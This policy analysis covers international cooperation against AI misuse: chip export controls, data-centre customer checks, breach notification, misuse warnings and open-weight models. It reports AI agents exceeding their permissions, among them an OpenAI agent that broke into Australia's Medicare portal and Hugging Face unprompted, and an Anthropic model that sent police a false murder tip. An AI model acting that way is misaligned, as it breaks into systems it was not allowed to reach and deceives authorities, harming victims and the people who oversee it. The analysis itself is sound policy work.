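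A government would soon need more than the advisory. The Next Web describes routing methods and accused companies but mentions no list of resellers or network addresses, so the government would have to ask the US agencies or the AI companies for those. It would also need to identify a criminal offence. Breaking an AI company's terms of service is usually a civil matter, but opening accounts with stolen cards or false identities may be fraud.

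Many governments will also question why they should help. The victims are American companies, and the resulting Chinese models are cheap and often free to download. The Next Web notes that the agencies alleged only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is weaker than saying that Beijing directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. A state that wants good relations with both the United States and China has little reason to investigate on this evidence alone.

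A host state has a better reason to care about the middlemen. A transfer station that hides a Chinese laboratory's requests can also hide a fraud gang's, and an AI company that wants to warn police about the gang then won't know which country to contact. The host state could therefore investigate transfer stations for its own purposes and let the United States benefit from the results.

The agencies recommended that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, which might harm users in third countries. If a clinic in Jakarta bought access through a reseller that also serves a distiller, it could receive altered answers to medical questions and have no way of knowing. A government that cooperates on distillation could ask for a promise that companies will instead block suspicious accounts openly, at least where people may rely on the answers for their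 health or safety.

### General warnings and the breach they missed

Some advisories give general warnings without naming anyone. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform cyberattacks within months. It urged governments and companies to repair faulty software, replace old systems and restrict access to critical ones, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea compromite sisteme guvernamentale și private în câteva luni*. The advice is sound, but most cybersecurity agencies have been giving it for years.

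The warning came shortly after the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Foreign defenders were therefore being told to hurry while losing some of the best tools for finding software flaws. A state that builds its defences around a partner's AI models should keep an alternative available.

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published its own notice. It described how OpenAI's models, during a test of their hacking abilities, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data. By then another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, but nobody in the government knew.

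### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the Australian government released to parliament. The agent was looking for figures on public medical spending as part of an internal OpenAI test. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

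No user had asked the agent to hack anything, and OpenAI says its models took actions it did not intend, so this was not model misuse in the usual sense. The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. But the Australian government faced the same problem it would have if a criminal had used ChatGPT to break in. The intrusion had happened on an Australian server, the only people who understood it worked for a company abroad, and that company could decide when to disclose it.

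OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and did not report the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for cybersecurity tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon, and began checking the flaw on Monday.

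| Stage | Days | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | 54 | OpenAI, by monitoring its agents; Services Australia, by monitoring its portal |
| From that record to the email | 29 | OpenAI |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 | Services Australia |

OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false report would have wasted the agency's time. But OpenAI could have sent a short unconfirmed notice in August and the details later. Checking also doesn't explain why OpenAI chose that mailbox, given that Altman had just met the deputy prime minister.

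The damage was small. The portal held combined statistics on health care, not individual patients' records, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said three other government websites might also have been affected but did not confirm it, according to Jose and Thomas (2026) in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*. Investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the break-in.

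Even Australia, a rich country with a capable cyber agency and its own AI safety institute, had nobody waiting for OpenAI's message. The nine-day delay inside the government would be easy to shorten. Services Australia, whose security centre already worked around the clock, could have given AI companies a phone number or set its mailbox to alert the duty officer whenever one of them wrote.

OpenAI's email went unread for more than 30 hours, and a delay like that will matter more when the intruder is hostile. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the time between someone finding a flaw and someone exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

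Australia had no general power to make OpenAI disclose the breach sooner. In plans drawn up in 2022, Services Australia acknowledged that it could not compel outside organisations to share information about a breach, even one that exposed identifiers the agency had issued, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it, as The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports. Albanese's government plans to introduce one in 2027.

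### Whether Washington's demand covers foreign victims

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had misbehaved on other organisations' websites. In July, one of them sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder while testing randomly chosen websites. Also on 9 October, the Trump administration announced that AI companies must notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, said the process was "not optional".

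The reported terms do not mention foreign governments, although a foreign government could reasonably argue that it is one of the "affected parties", since the phrase is not limited by nationality. The surrounding measures are domestic. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the task force expected companies to cooperate with federal and state police. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) explains that the task force also planned a reporting system to give the US government early warning of breaches. President Trump wrote that the companies had confirmed "their responsibilities to the American People" under the voluntary accord that preceded the task force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

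The demand also seems to have little legal force over anyone. It named no penalties, and the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting six days later. On 17 October its head, Jay Clayton, was still only considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. In November officials recommended that agencies encourage reporting by limiting companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, according to Shorouk News, an Egyptian outlet citing Bloomberg.

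The October demand might cover a foreign government but gives that government nothing to enforce. The demand also concerns incidents that the companies' models cause. The reported terms don't clearly oblige a company to tell Mexico that a user has stolen Mexican tax records.

In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic discovered the false tip 72 days after its model sent it and told the police nine days later. In the Canberra case, OpenAI took 54 days to record the Medicare breach and another 29 to report it. The totals are nearly the same, 81 and 83 days, but the American police waited about a third as long once the company knew. Two cases can't show that companies treat foreigners worse, especially as Anthropic made its discovery after the public anger over the Medicare breach. In both, finding the incident took longer than reporting it, so a notification deadline that starts at discovery would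 not have affected most of the delay.

A foreign government could ask the White House to confirm in writing that "affected parties" includes foreign public bodies. It could also ask for notices about unreleased models. In September, the administration's draft framework had no process for publicly reporting harm from such models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Medicare case involved an internal agent.

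### The network of AI safety institutes

Governments have a shared body for testing AI models, though it may not be the natural place for warnings like these. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. According to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from NIST, the US standards agency, its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its work more accurately.

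In their first joint exercise, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on its general academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its abilities in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results, so two countries can test the same model and disagree about it without either making a mistake.

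A second exercise tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Kenya, Australia, Canada, the EU, France and South Korea took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The languages included Kiswahili, which tens of millions of people speak but few American reviewers can read.

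Such results can help a government detect misuse indirectly. If a model refuses to write a scam message in English but writes one in Kiswahili, Kenyan police can expect more convincing scams in that language, and the government can press the developer to fix the fault. Taking part in the tests also gives Kenyan staff experience they couldn't easily get from a course. But a test cannot identify anyone who is running a scam.

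The network does not appear to handle misuse cases. Its four priorities are safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to interpreting tests, and inclusion and information sharing. None involves receiving reports about real users or incidents. Australia's institute, a member, learned of the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email, at about the same time as the prime minister's office, so membership did not give it early warning.

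Giving the network casework would probably be a mistake. Its members need the trust of AI developers, and some might lose it if they began passing names to police. Most also lack the legal powers and secure systems to hold evidence about suspects. They could still help by telling police what a model can do or whether a company's account of an incident makes sense. Malaysia, Indonesia and Mexico were not founding members, so they would get even this help only if a member chose to give it.

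### American and Chinese offers

At the network's launch, the United States set aside $3.8 million through USAID, its foreign aid agency, for work in partner countries on safe and responsible AI, including research on fake images and text. Other contributions brought the total for research on such content to more than $11 million. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025, so partner countries should not count on that money. Since then, the administration's main offer has been the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American chips, models, applications and security measures. The packages may include tools for protecting a data centre, but their main purpose is to sell American technology.

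In 2024 China sponsored a resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus. It then issued an action plan that promised ten training workshops by the end of 2025, along with help on infrastructure, skills and data. In 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai.

Both countries mostly offer to help others use AI. Neither offer focuses on teaching police to trace a misused account or customs officers to find missing chips, so a state that wants this training has to ask for it. It can accept courses from both countries, but accepting software requires more care, because a donor that installs and maintains a program may also be able to see what the police are searching for.

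### What export-control aid achieved

Governments have helped one another find dangerous goods for decades. The US State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS) programme began in the 1990s, when US officials feared that nuclear material would leak out of the former Soviet Union. It helps partner states draft export laws, trains licensing officials and customs officers, and supplies equipment such as radiation detectors. Some partners have also received Tracker, software for handling export licences.

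UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. States report their laws to a committee and can ask it for help. The committee passes their requests to possible donors but doesn't provide training or equipment itself.

Such pressure and help produced results in Malaysia, but slowly. In 2003 investigators discovered that a Malaysian factory had made centrifuge parts for Libya's secret nuclear programme. Malaysia then had no comprehensive export-control law, and it passed the Strategic Trade Act in 2010 after years of American encouragement and training. When Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips in July 2025, it relied on the Act's clause covering unlisted goods that an exporter suspects will be misused. The Act therefore helped with a problem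 that nobody had foreseen in 2010, although it reportedly did not stop Nvidia servers from reaching Shanghai.

Donated equipment has a worse record. In 2002 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found that about half of the fixed radiation detectors given to one former Soviet country had never been installed or did not work. The same could easily happen to software for tracking chips. Donors should pay for upkeep as well as installation, and check after six months how many people have logged in.

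Much of this carries over to AI chips. Customs officers who have learned to recognise centrifuge parts can learn to recognise a server with Nvidia chips, and a committee like the one under Resolution 1540 could match states that need inspectors with states that have them. But governments agree less about the danger of AI chips. Almost all want to keep nuclear material from terrorists, but many see no harm in renting chips to a Chinese company, and training won't make their officers search hard for something their own government doesn't mind.

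### What banks' reports achieved

Financial intelligence is a closer model for warnings about people. The Egmont Group, which links national financial intelligence units, has let them exchange reports directly since the 1990s. A unit can send information to another, whether or not it was asked, without a court case. Under the group's principles, the receiving unit may use the information only for the agreed purpose and needs the sender's permission before passing it to anyone else, such as the police or a tax office.

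The group can also enforce its rules. In 2017 it suspended Nigeria's unit over worries about leaks of confidential information and the unit's lack of independence from the country's anti-corruption police. In 2018 Nigeria passed a law making the unit independent, and the group readmitted it within months. Years of advice had not produced this reform, but Nigeria valued access to other countries' information enough to make it.

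The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, sends assessors to check each country's laws against the rules and judge separately whether those laws work in practice. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But it found that many still struggled to prosecute complex cross-border cases or to stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies. A similar review of AI assistance should count how many warnings led to an arrest, a closed account or a protected victim, because counting new laws and trained officers would probably make the assistance look much more effective than it was.

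Financial intelligence units have information to exchange because banks in nearly every country must report suspicious transactions. Few countries require anything similar of AI companies or data centres, and most of the companies with useful records are American. Even if the members of a network on AI misuse had equal standing, the United States would start with most of the information. Small states could still contribute victims' complaints, local payment records and customs data, which American companies cannot see.

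### Mali and the conditions for help

A tool that maps a fraud gang's contacts can map a protest movement just as easily. In Mali, which has been under military rule since 2020, one consultant for the national security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects data from the country's mobile operators and compiles dossiers on people. Anthropic banned the account. The government then ran the system locally with other AI models, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*.

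Refusing to provide software can still be worthwhile, even if one consultant can build such a system and a ban doesn't stop it. Mali's government already had legal or practical control over its mobile operators, but it could not get a Malian exile's private conversations with a foreign chatbot, or the name behind an anonymous account, without help from abroad. Donors should set the strictest conditions on information that the recipient cannot obtain in any other way.

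Governments have used anti-crime systems against critics before. In 2020, Serbia's anti-money-laundering office used powers meant for finding terrorist funds to ask banks for the transactions of dozens of journalists and civil society groups. An agreement that allows sharing information for "security" or "extremism" would be open to the same misuse.

The agreement should instead list particular acts, such as theft by deception, breaking into computers, sexual abuse of children or planned violence against people. It should exclude criticism of officials, peaceful protest and the spreading of "false news", even if local law makes them crimes. As in the Egmont Group, the police would need the sender's consent before giving a name to an intelligence service.

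The sender should also begin with the least revealing information. Network addresses and web domains are enough for an agency to check whether someone has attacked its servers. The sender can add names once an officer has opened a case, and every name should have a deletion date. It should share extracts from a chat only when the case depends on them. For training, made-up records work nearly as well as real ones.

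Audits can be fairly cheap if the software records who made each search and for which case. Suppose officers run 2,000 searches a year and 5 per cent of them are improper. An auditor who checks 60 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, because the chance of missing them all is:

0.95^60 = about 0.05

If only 1 per cent of searches are improper, the auditor needs to check about 300 for the same chance of finding one. This works only if the auditor can recognise an improper search, so a body outside the police and intelligence services must be able to open the case file and check whether the case is real. If no such body exists, a donor should limit its help to things like public advisories and general training.

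The donor should also accept the same limits on the purpose, storage and onward sharing of data as the recipient. The recipient could be sending it the names of fraud victims and details of vulnerable government servers, which the donor might use for espionage or trade talks.

A donor can stop sending warnings, or let a software licence expire if the program needs renewing every few months, but it cannot take back names it has shared or training it has given. It therefore makes sense to start with the financial crime or child protection police, whose skills are less useful for political surveillance, and to offer more after a year of clean audits. Even if the donor later suspends the agreement, it should keep one channel open for immediate threats to life, because the people in danger did not break the rules.

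## How foreign assistance compares with domestic controls

A donor can stop helping at any time, so a state needs to know what it could do alone and how much the supplier state's own rules would protect it anyway. Most states will end up using a mix of three options. The supplier state can control chips and models at the source, as the United States does with its November 2026 rule. The assisted state can make and enforce its own laws, such as a duty on data centres to name their customers. Or the two states can exchange warnings, evidence, training and tools.

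| | Supplier state's controls at the source | Assisted state's controls at home | Assistance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Controlled chips almost anywhere, but only the users that the supplier state wants to stop | Anyone on its territory, but few records held abroad | Whatever foreign companies and agencies know and agree to share |
| Speed | Months or years to write a rule, then days to stop a shipment | Often needs a new law and new staff | Hours for an urgent warning, up to two years for formal evidence |
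| Cost | Little for the supplier state, lost investment for the host state | Inspectors, police and software | Staff to handle what arrives |
| Legal force | Strong over companies that need American chips | Full at home, weak abroad | None without a treaty, a law or a court order |
| Dependence on another's goodwill | Complete, since the assisted state has no say | Low | High |
| Risk of abuse | The supplier state can use access as a weapon in trade or foreign policy | The government can turn its records against critics | Either side can misuse the other's data |

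### Coverage and speed

US officials can delay a chip shipment to Johor or São Paulo, but the November rule gives them no reason to look for a scam gang. Although Malaysian police can investigate anyone in Malaysia for any crime, they can't order a company in San Francisco to hand over its records.

Assistance mainly covers misuse that AI companies can see, which seems to be most documented misuse. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, reports that most known criminal activity has involved closed models, which companies run on their own servers. But those companies also publish most of the threat reports, and nobody is in a position to report on a gang that has downloaded a model, so the true share of closed models is probably lower by an unknown amount.

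Domestic controls can be slow to arrive. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, said that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres. The United States issued its rule against the practice a year later. Malaysia's data centre bill will not reach Parliament until 2027. A company's warning needs no new law and can arrive within an hour, if the company has decided to send it and knows whom to call.

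### Legal force, goodwill and abuse

Foreign data centres have reason to follow the November rule because they want more American chips, but an American court might strike down parts of it. A host state that had relied on those parts instead of writing its own law would then have no law of its own to replace them.

Foreign assistance depends at every step on the goodwill of whoever provides it. OpenAI decides whether a user is dangerous enough to report, and US officials decided how much to tell Singapore about Megaspeed. An assisted state can count only on its domestic controls, although laws do little without staff to enforce them.

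Domestic controls carry their own risk, because a government could use a register of who rents computing power to identify newspapers and opposition groups that rent it. Withholding foreign help doesn't always prevent such abuse, as Mali's surveillance system showed. A supplier state can also misuse its position, for example by using monthly reports on chip shipments in trade talks.

### What the controls cost

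Most of the economic loss from source controls falls on the host state. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that Malaysia's growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in the worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That case assumes that data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is delayed. Malaysia's economy grew 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, so it could absorb the loss.

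The worst case may not be very unlikely. Morgan Stanley's analysts think US chip curbs could take about 0.2 percentage points off growth in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Sees Asean Stock Opportunity Despite US Chip Curb* (2026). They expect the slowdown to be temporary because American companies may fill some of the gap.

These estimates are uncertain because nobody knows how much of Malaysia's capacity serves Chinese customers. Analysts put it at 30 to 45 per cent, according to The Business Times' *Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres*. But the central bank's governor said that Chinese firms make up only 13 per cent of the sector's 120 companies, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia says growth stronger than expected but AI risks loom* (2026) reports. Both figures could be true if the Chinese firms are unusually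 large, or if Malaysian operators rent to Chinese customers. The lack of a customer list therefore hampers Malaysia's economists as well as its investigators.

The losses will also be uneven. Malaysia's data centre builders work mostly for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and analysts expect them to be fairly safe, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). Operators with Chinese tenants are much more exposed.

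Malaysia's economy produces roughly RM2 trillion a year, so CIMB's worst case would cost a little under US$1 billion. That is several times the annual budget of the American unit that oversees banks' reports of suspicious transactions. A Malaysian office to monitor data centres would cost far less. The office couldn't remove the US rule, but US officials consider a country's enforcement when they review licences, so a competent office might recover part of the loss.

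### Where the customers go

Restrictions also push customers elsewhere. In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. People with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that Chinese companies then trained more of their models in Southeast Asia.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, may have tried to move its computing to another country again. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, accused it of using servers with advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026), which relays a CNBC report based on four unnamed sources, says the company also looked for chips in Europe. The talks reportedly concerned clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia Blackwell chips, and one source said they continued after Kratsios's accusation.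 UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe* adds that no source said Moonshot had closed a deal and that the company did not respond to CNBC.

Controls may have some effect even before they exist. A source said that Moonshot would have had to pay 30 to 50 per cent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, because operators and their lenders wanted protection in case the US government later banned such deals.

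Europe is no longer an easy way out, because the November rule's limit on remote access applies there too. If the chips were B200s, the calculation would be:

8,000 × 36,000 = 288 million TPP

This is 24 times the threshold of 12 million, so a European operator would need a licence to serve Moonshot. But the five countries where most buyers need a licence just to import the chips are all outside Europe, so US officials would have fewer chances to notice the deal. Investors can also see the difference, and DBS, a Singapore bank, expects that some investment could shift to places with "fewer regulatory hurdles", according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*.

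Customers can also switch to Chinese chips. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, says US controls leave the whole Chinese market to China's own chipmakers. They can't yet meet demand, although Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thinks that could start to change in 2027. Beijing is also pushing the market towards Chinese chips. It blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 after Washington had agreed to allow them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. If Southeast Asian data centres began to fill with Chinese chips, the United States would lose much of its control over them, and the host states would have only their own laws to regulate them.

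On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, use of the leading Chinese laboratories' systems tripled in June 2026, while use of the top American ones rose by two-thirds. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* attributes the growing use of Chinese models partly to Washington's unpredictable policy on access to American ones. Price probably matters more, since a typical test task cost $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model and $2.75 with Anthropic's Fable. Nearly all of these users are harmless, but if a fraud gang switches to a Chinese model, no American company can warn anyone about it.

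### Which tasks gain from cooperation

Governments can't cooperate on everything, because negotiations take time and officials. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, give four reasons to choose an issue for international action:

- Cross-border effects. The harm occurs in a different country from the company or the user.
- Regulatory arbitrage. Companies avoid strict rules by moving somewhere else.
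- Uneven capacity. Some governments lack the staff or knowledge to do the work.
- Interoperability. National rules that don't fit together cost money or leave gaps.

They applied these tests to nine policy areas and found strong benefits from cooperation in overseeing compute providers, monitoring incidents, evaluating models, managing risk, and recording where online content came from. The benefits were lower or mixed for chip distribution, data privacy, the sources of training data, and bias. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary from one of the institutes that took part, recommends leaving those four areas mainly to national governments.

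Checks on cloud customers meet all four tests. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Jakarta if the checks in Johor are too strict, few host states have inspectors who understand shell companies, and a provider with sites in six countries would rather use one form than a different one for each country. Egan and Heim urged the United States to align its scheme with those of its partners. Warnings about dangerous users also do well on the tests, mainly because the AI company and the victims are so often in different countries.

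*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes standard procedures for sharing information, conducting joint investigations and collecting evidence on AI misuse, modeled on the Budapest Convention. This is sensible, but the convention's own second protocol still lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect, so states shouldn't wait for a new treaty.

Deciding which acts are crimes and counting the chips in a building are both mostly domestic tasks. Counting is mostly domestic because only the host state can order an operator to allow entry.

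The low rating for chip distribution is harder to accept, because tracking chips after they are sold requires cooperation at least as much as customer checks do. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so the United States can decide largely alone who may buy them, but no single government can trace a server that passes through Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia.

Small states have particular trouble with arbitrage. *AI regulation*, a scholarly analysis, describes it as a three-step game. A government regulates, companies comply or evade, and the government then tolerates some evasion or extends its rules across borders. The United States has now extended its rules, but Malaysia can't do that alone because it has no product that foreign data centres need. It would have to agree on common rules with its neighbours.

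### Whether controls by country are failing

The Atlantic Council's article *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (July 2026) is more pessimistic about control at the source. It argues that lists of countries and companies stay the same while the listed companies keep restructuring.

Its main example is access to AI models. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI and Google supplied services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to China's military. The sales were legal because export restrictions did not cover subsidiaries buying AI services. AI companies also set different rules, so a customer that one company turns away can try another. Google allows use in Singapore and Hong Kong but bans distillation, while Anthropic limits access in Hong Kong as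 well as mainland China.

The spyware trade is an earlier example of companies avoiding domestic controls by operating abroad. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to control spyware exports under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers arms and technology with military uses. Some states never joined and others enforced the controls loosely, so sellers set up subsidiaries where the rules were weaker. When export controls restricted QuaDream, an Israeli company, it used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers.

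These examples show that determined companies can get around a list. They don't show how many companies gave up, paid more or waited longer, as Moonshot might have had to in Europe. The argument is also slightly out of date. Since November, the US chip rules have applied based on where a customer's ultimate parent company is located, so they now cover a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. But they don't clearly stop OpenAI from answering that subsidiary's requests on servers in the United States.

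The Atlantic Council wants governments to keep export controls but also regulate the whole chain of resellers, subsidiaries and investors, track key people who move to new companies, screen investments, and bring in allies. Its advice on resellers would help an assisted state most, because the same middlemen can hide a fraud gang. Tracking individuals is riskier because someone could lose a job over a former employer, so any list of tracked people needs an appeal process.

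Dennis and colleagues would presumably agree about resellers and allies. The disagreement is over chip sales and model access, where one supplier state can still make it harder for a barred company to get chips or models but can no longer expect to prevent it.

### A fraud ring and a barred firm

RUSI notes that in July 2026 OpenAI reported disrupting a scam network in Cambodia. The network used ChatGPT for investment fraud, romance fraud and impersonating law enforcement.

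US chip controls can't stop a scam ring in Cambodia that needs only an OpenAI account. Police in the victims' countries have complaints, bank transfers and phone numbers, but they may see forty separate thefts where OpenAI sees one group of accounts. Cambodian police can make arrests if they know where to go. Assistance is the best option here because it can combine what each of them knows. It still needs working police forces in Cambodia and the victims' countries, since a ring that loses only its accounts can open new ones the next day.

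Source controls are better suited to stopping a barred firm that rents chips. The United States wants to stop the firm, US law covers the chips, and the data centre will need more of them. The host state's law can require the data centre to name its tenant and can give officials the right to enter the building. Assistance helps the two governments compare records, although the host state may not want to lose a paying customer. If Moonshot did use chips in Thailand, for example, it isn't obvious that anyone in Thailand was worse off.

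### A group with its own machines

If a group downloads an open-weight model and runs it on servers in a rented house, the developer can't see the prompts or withdraw the model. There is no cloud provider to check the customer, and the police have no company to ask for records. The group could also remove any safeguards the developer built in, though it may not have to. When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model helped with hacking tasks without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

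Chip controls have little effect on this group either. Running Kimi K3 takes at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A smaller model needs only one. Eight chips would cost very roughly $350,000 at the price per chip that Indosat paid for the older GB200. Together they amount to about 430,000 TPP, or less than 4 per cent of the US threshold. The group might still need a licence to import them into Malaysia, but it could get around this by buying them illegally from somebody already there.

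The best open-weight models are now about three months behind the best public closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they haven't released.

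The gap in hacking ability seems a little wider. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A later joint test of Kimi K3, announced in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), had more mixed results. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent. But Kimi K3 also broke all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The network was small and undefended, but many real ones arguably are too.

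These figures understate the gap for a group with modest equipment. According to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scores about 10 points below the leading closed model on a general index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. This gap matters for hacking into a ministry, but much less for romance fraud, which needs fluent messages and patience.

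The police can still investigate the harm when criminals run a model on their own machines. Fraudsters need phone numbers and bank accounts whatever model they use, hackers leave traces on the networks they enter, and victims complain. If detectives find the machines, they may contain the prompts. Because that evidence would already be in the country, the police could seize it under local law without a treaty or a foreign company's help. RUSI wants the United Kingdom to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before serious criminals use them routinely. Other states could clarify their own laws too, and train a few officers to copy data from an AI server without destroying it.

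They can also make targets harder to attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, repair flaws within hours, disconnect old machines that nobody can maintain, and keep tested backups. None of this is new, as the centre's Peter Haigh admits, but it is more urgent now. Two closed OpenAI models recently broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and no active defenders. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, anyone with enough chips could have a similar ability by the middle of 2027, though AISI does not predict that the gap will hold.

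An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It favours strengthening government and private systems, and compares police operations against cybercrime to mowing the lawn. One such operation had just taken down 106 servers and domains belonging to a criminal network. The comparison is fair, but work that has to be repeated can still be worth doing. As long as many criminals still use ChatGPT and Claude, closing accounts and warning the police will stop some of them, and the months before better open-weight models arrive give defenders time to fix weaknesses.

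### Why two sets of controls can miss the same cases

A state that has both domestic controls and foreign assistance will catch more than it would with either alone, but perhaps not as much as it expects. If domestic controls catch a share p of cases and assistance catches a share q, the usual formula is:

Share caught by at least one = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

If p is 30 per cent and q is 40 per cent, the two together catch 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58 per cent, of cases. This figure is correct only if they fail independently, meaning that a case one misses is no harder than average for the other to catch.

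Now suppose that both rely on the same company's records, which contain signs of only half of all cases. To catch 30 per cent of all cases, domestic controls must find 60 per cent of those in the records. Assistance must find 80 per cent of them. If the two are independent within that half, the calculation becomes:

0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.46

The state catches 46 per cent of cases rather than 58. Even with better officers, it can't catch more than 50 per cent, because the other half never appear in the records.

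| How the two overlap | Caught out of 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| They fail independently | 580 |
| Both use records that cover half of all cases | 460 |
| Everything domestic controls catch, assistance catches too | 400 |
| Domestic controls catch only cases that assistance misses | 700 |

Malaysia's trade ministry could easily ask data centres for a copy of the customer information they must now give chip suppliers. The Business Times reports that banks including Citigroup and Standard Chartered are now asking data centres similar questions before they lend. All three checks rely on what the data centre operator believes about its tenants, so if a tenant has deceived the operator, the supplier, the ministry and the bank will be deceived too.

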